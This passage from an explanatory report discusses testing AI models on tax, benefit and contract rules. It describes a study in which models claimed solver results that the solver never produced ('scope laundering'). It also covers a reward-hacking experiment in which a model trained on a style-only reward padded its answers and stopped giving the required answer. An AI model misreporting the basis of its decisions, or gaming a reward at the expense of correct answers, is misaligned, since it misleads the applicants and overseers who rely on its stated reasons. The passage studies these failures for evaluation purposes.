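It isn't possible to tell from the scores on the last kind of question which step failed. Tax benchmarks can separate the steps better. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests the calculation of a tax return separately from gathering the facts. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses SARA, a benchmark with nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. SARA's creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a mistake in applying the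 text or in arithmetic.

That is only true if the reference answers are right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of such tests, lists a SARA answer that is unsupported because a tax rate is missing, and another benchmark that gives conflicting answers for identical inputs. A model that applied the text correctly would lose marks on such questions.

How often a test uses each condition matters here too. The 500 questions in *SNAP scenarios* reflect how often different types of payment error occur in national quality-control data. This is a sensible way to test whether a model would help with common mistakes, but it means there will be few questions about a condition that officials rarely get wrong.

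### Inspecting the code and believing the reason

Offices can check rules translated into code more thoroughly than they can check a model's decisions. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab have encoded tax rules so that each one lists the facts it needs, the condition for applying it, the form field it fills in and its official source. An accountant checked every rule against that source. A tester can also run such code on an invented household, change one fact at a time, and rely on the results until someone edits the code.

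A missing exception is as easy to overlook in code as in the readable rules learned from the hospital-visit claims. To find one, the accountant would have to go through the regulations and look for the code that implements each provision.

A model that decides claims directly can write a reason for each decision, but the reason may not be what produced the decision. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it, or did neither. They compared the accuracy of three methods:

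| Model | Model answers directly | Model translates, then reports the result itself | Model translates, solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

In the middle column, the models were told to base their answer on a solver's result for the formulas. All five sometimes reported a result that the real solver did not reach from the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because the answer seems to come from a logical proof that never took place.

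For every model, the reported answers were still right more often than the solver's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to assumptions the models made without stating them. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Such an assumption is often reasonable in a contract. In a benefit claim, however, it could be an unchecked fact about the household, and an applicant who read the official reason would not know that the decision depended on it.

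The results in the last column are a reason not to rely on the solver alone. With translations from three models, the solver scored between 42% and 48%, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

A model's behaviour also depends on how developers trained it before it received the rule. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the formula measures a feature that merely accompanies good answers, the model learns to produce that feature instead of good answers. Such a formula has the same fault as labels copied from clerks who checked only for a pension.

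Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built an extreme example. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question from LegalBench, with this reward:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They measured each quantity in standard deviations from the model's average before training, capped at three. The score did not depend on whether the answer was correct. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The instructions required every response to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

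The results on 320 test questions were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave the required answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the entire fall in accuracy, since 65.7% of 10.9% is 7.2%. The model appeared to improve when it did answer, but it gave only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54% to one in five, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model kept its legal ability.

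The model could write at most 256 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), or roughly 193 words. The reward for length kept rising up to 308 words, which would take about 400 tokens. Responses therefore grew until they reached the limit, averaging 250 tokens in the second half of training. The answer was supposed to come last, so the limit cut it off. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 67 words, so growing from 108 words to 193 earned about 0.38 points, while losing the answer carried no penalty.

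Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is optimal under a reward of this kind. They assume that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and legal terms, whether or not it gives an answer. For any policy, or way of responding, there is then another that has the same average style but never answers. The two policies earn the same reward because the formula has no term for answering. A policy that sometimes replies with a bare "Answer: Yes" does worse, because that reply scores about −1.1.

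The proof shows that a long response without an answer is optimal, but a long response that ends with an answer earns the same reward, so it is optimal too. The reward therefore gives the model no reason either to answer or to withhold an answer. The token limit is what discourages answering, because an answer takes up space that could go to more rewarded text. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which. They also trained only one model, once.

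They suggest penalizing responses that leave out the answer, and estimate that the penalty would need to be at least 0.5 points, more than the 0.38 that the extra length earned. They also suggest asking for the answer first, so that the limit doesn't cut it off, and having the reward for length stop rising before the text reaches the limit. Another proposed remedy is to reward correct answers. For a short correct answer to compete with a long evasive one, correctness would have to be worth more than about two points, the difference between −1.1 and the average of about 1.0 late in training.

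Few developers would leave correctness out of a reward, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how commercial models behave. Even a reward for correct answers can let a model ignore a condition. On fail-many claims for the hospital-visit benefit, a model that ignored two conditions would still receive about 99% of the reward. Stating all six conditions in the prompt would make this less likely, but the reward would do very little to correct a model that skipped one.
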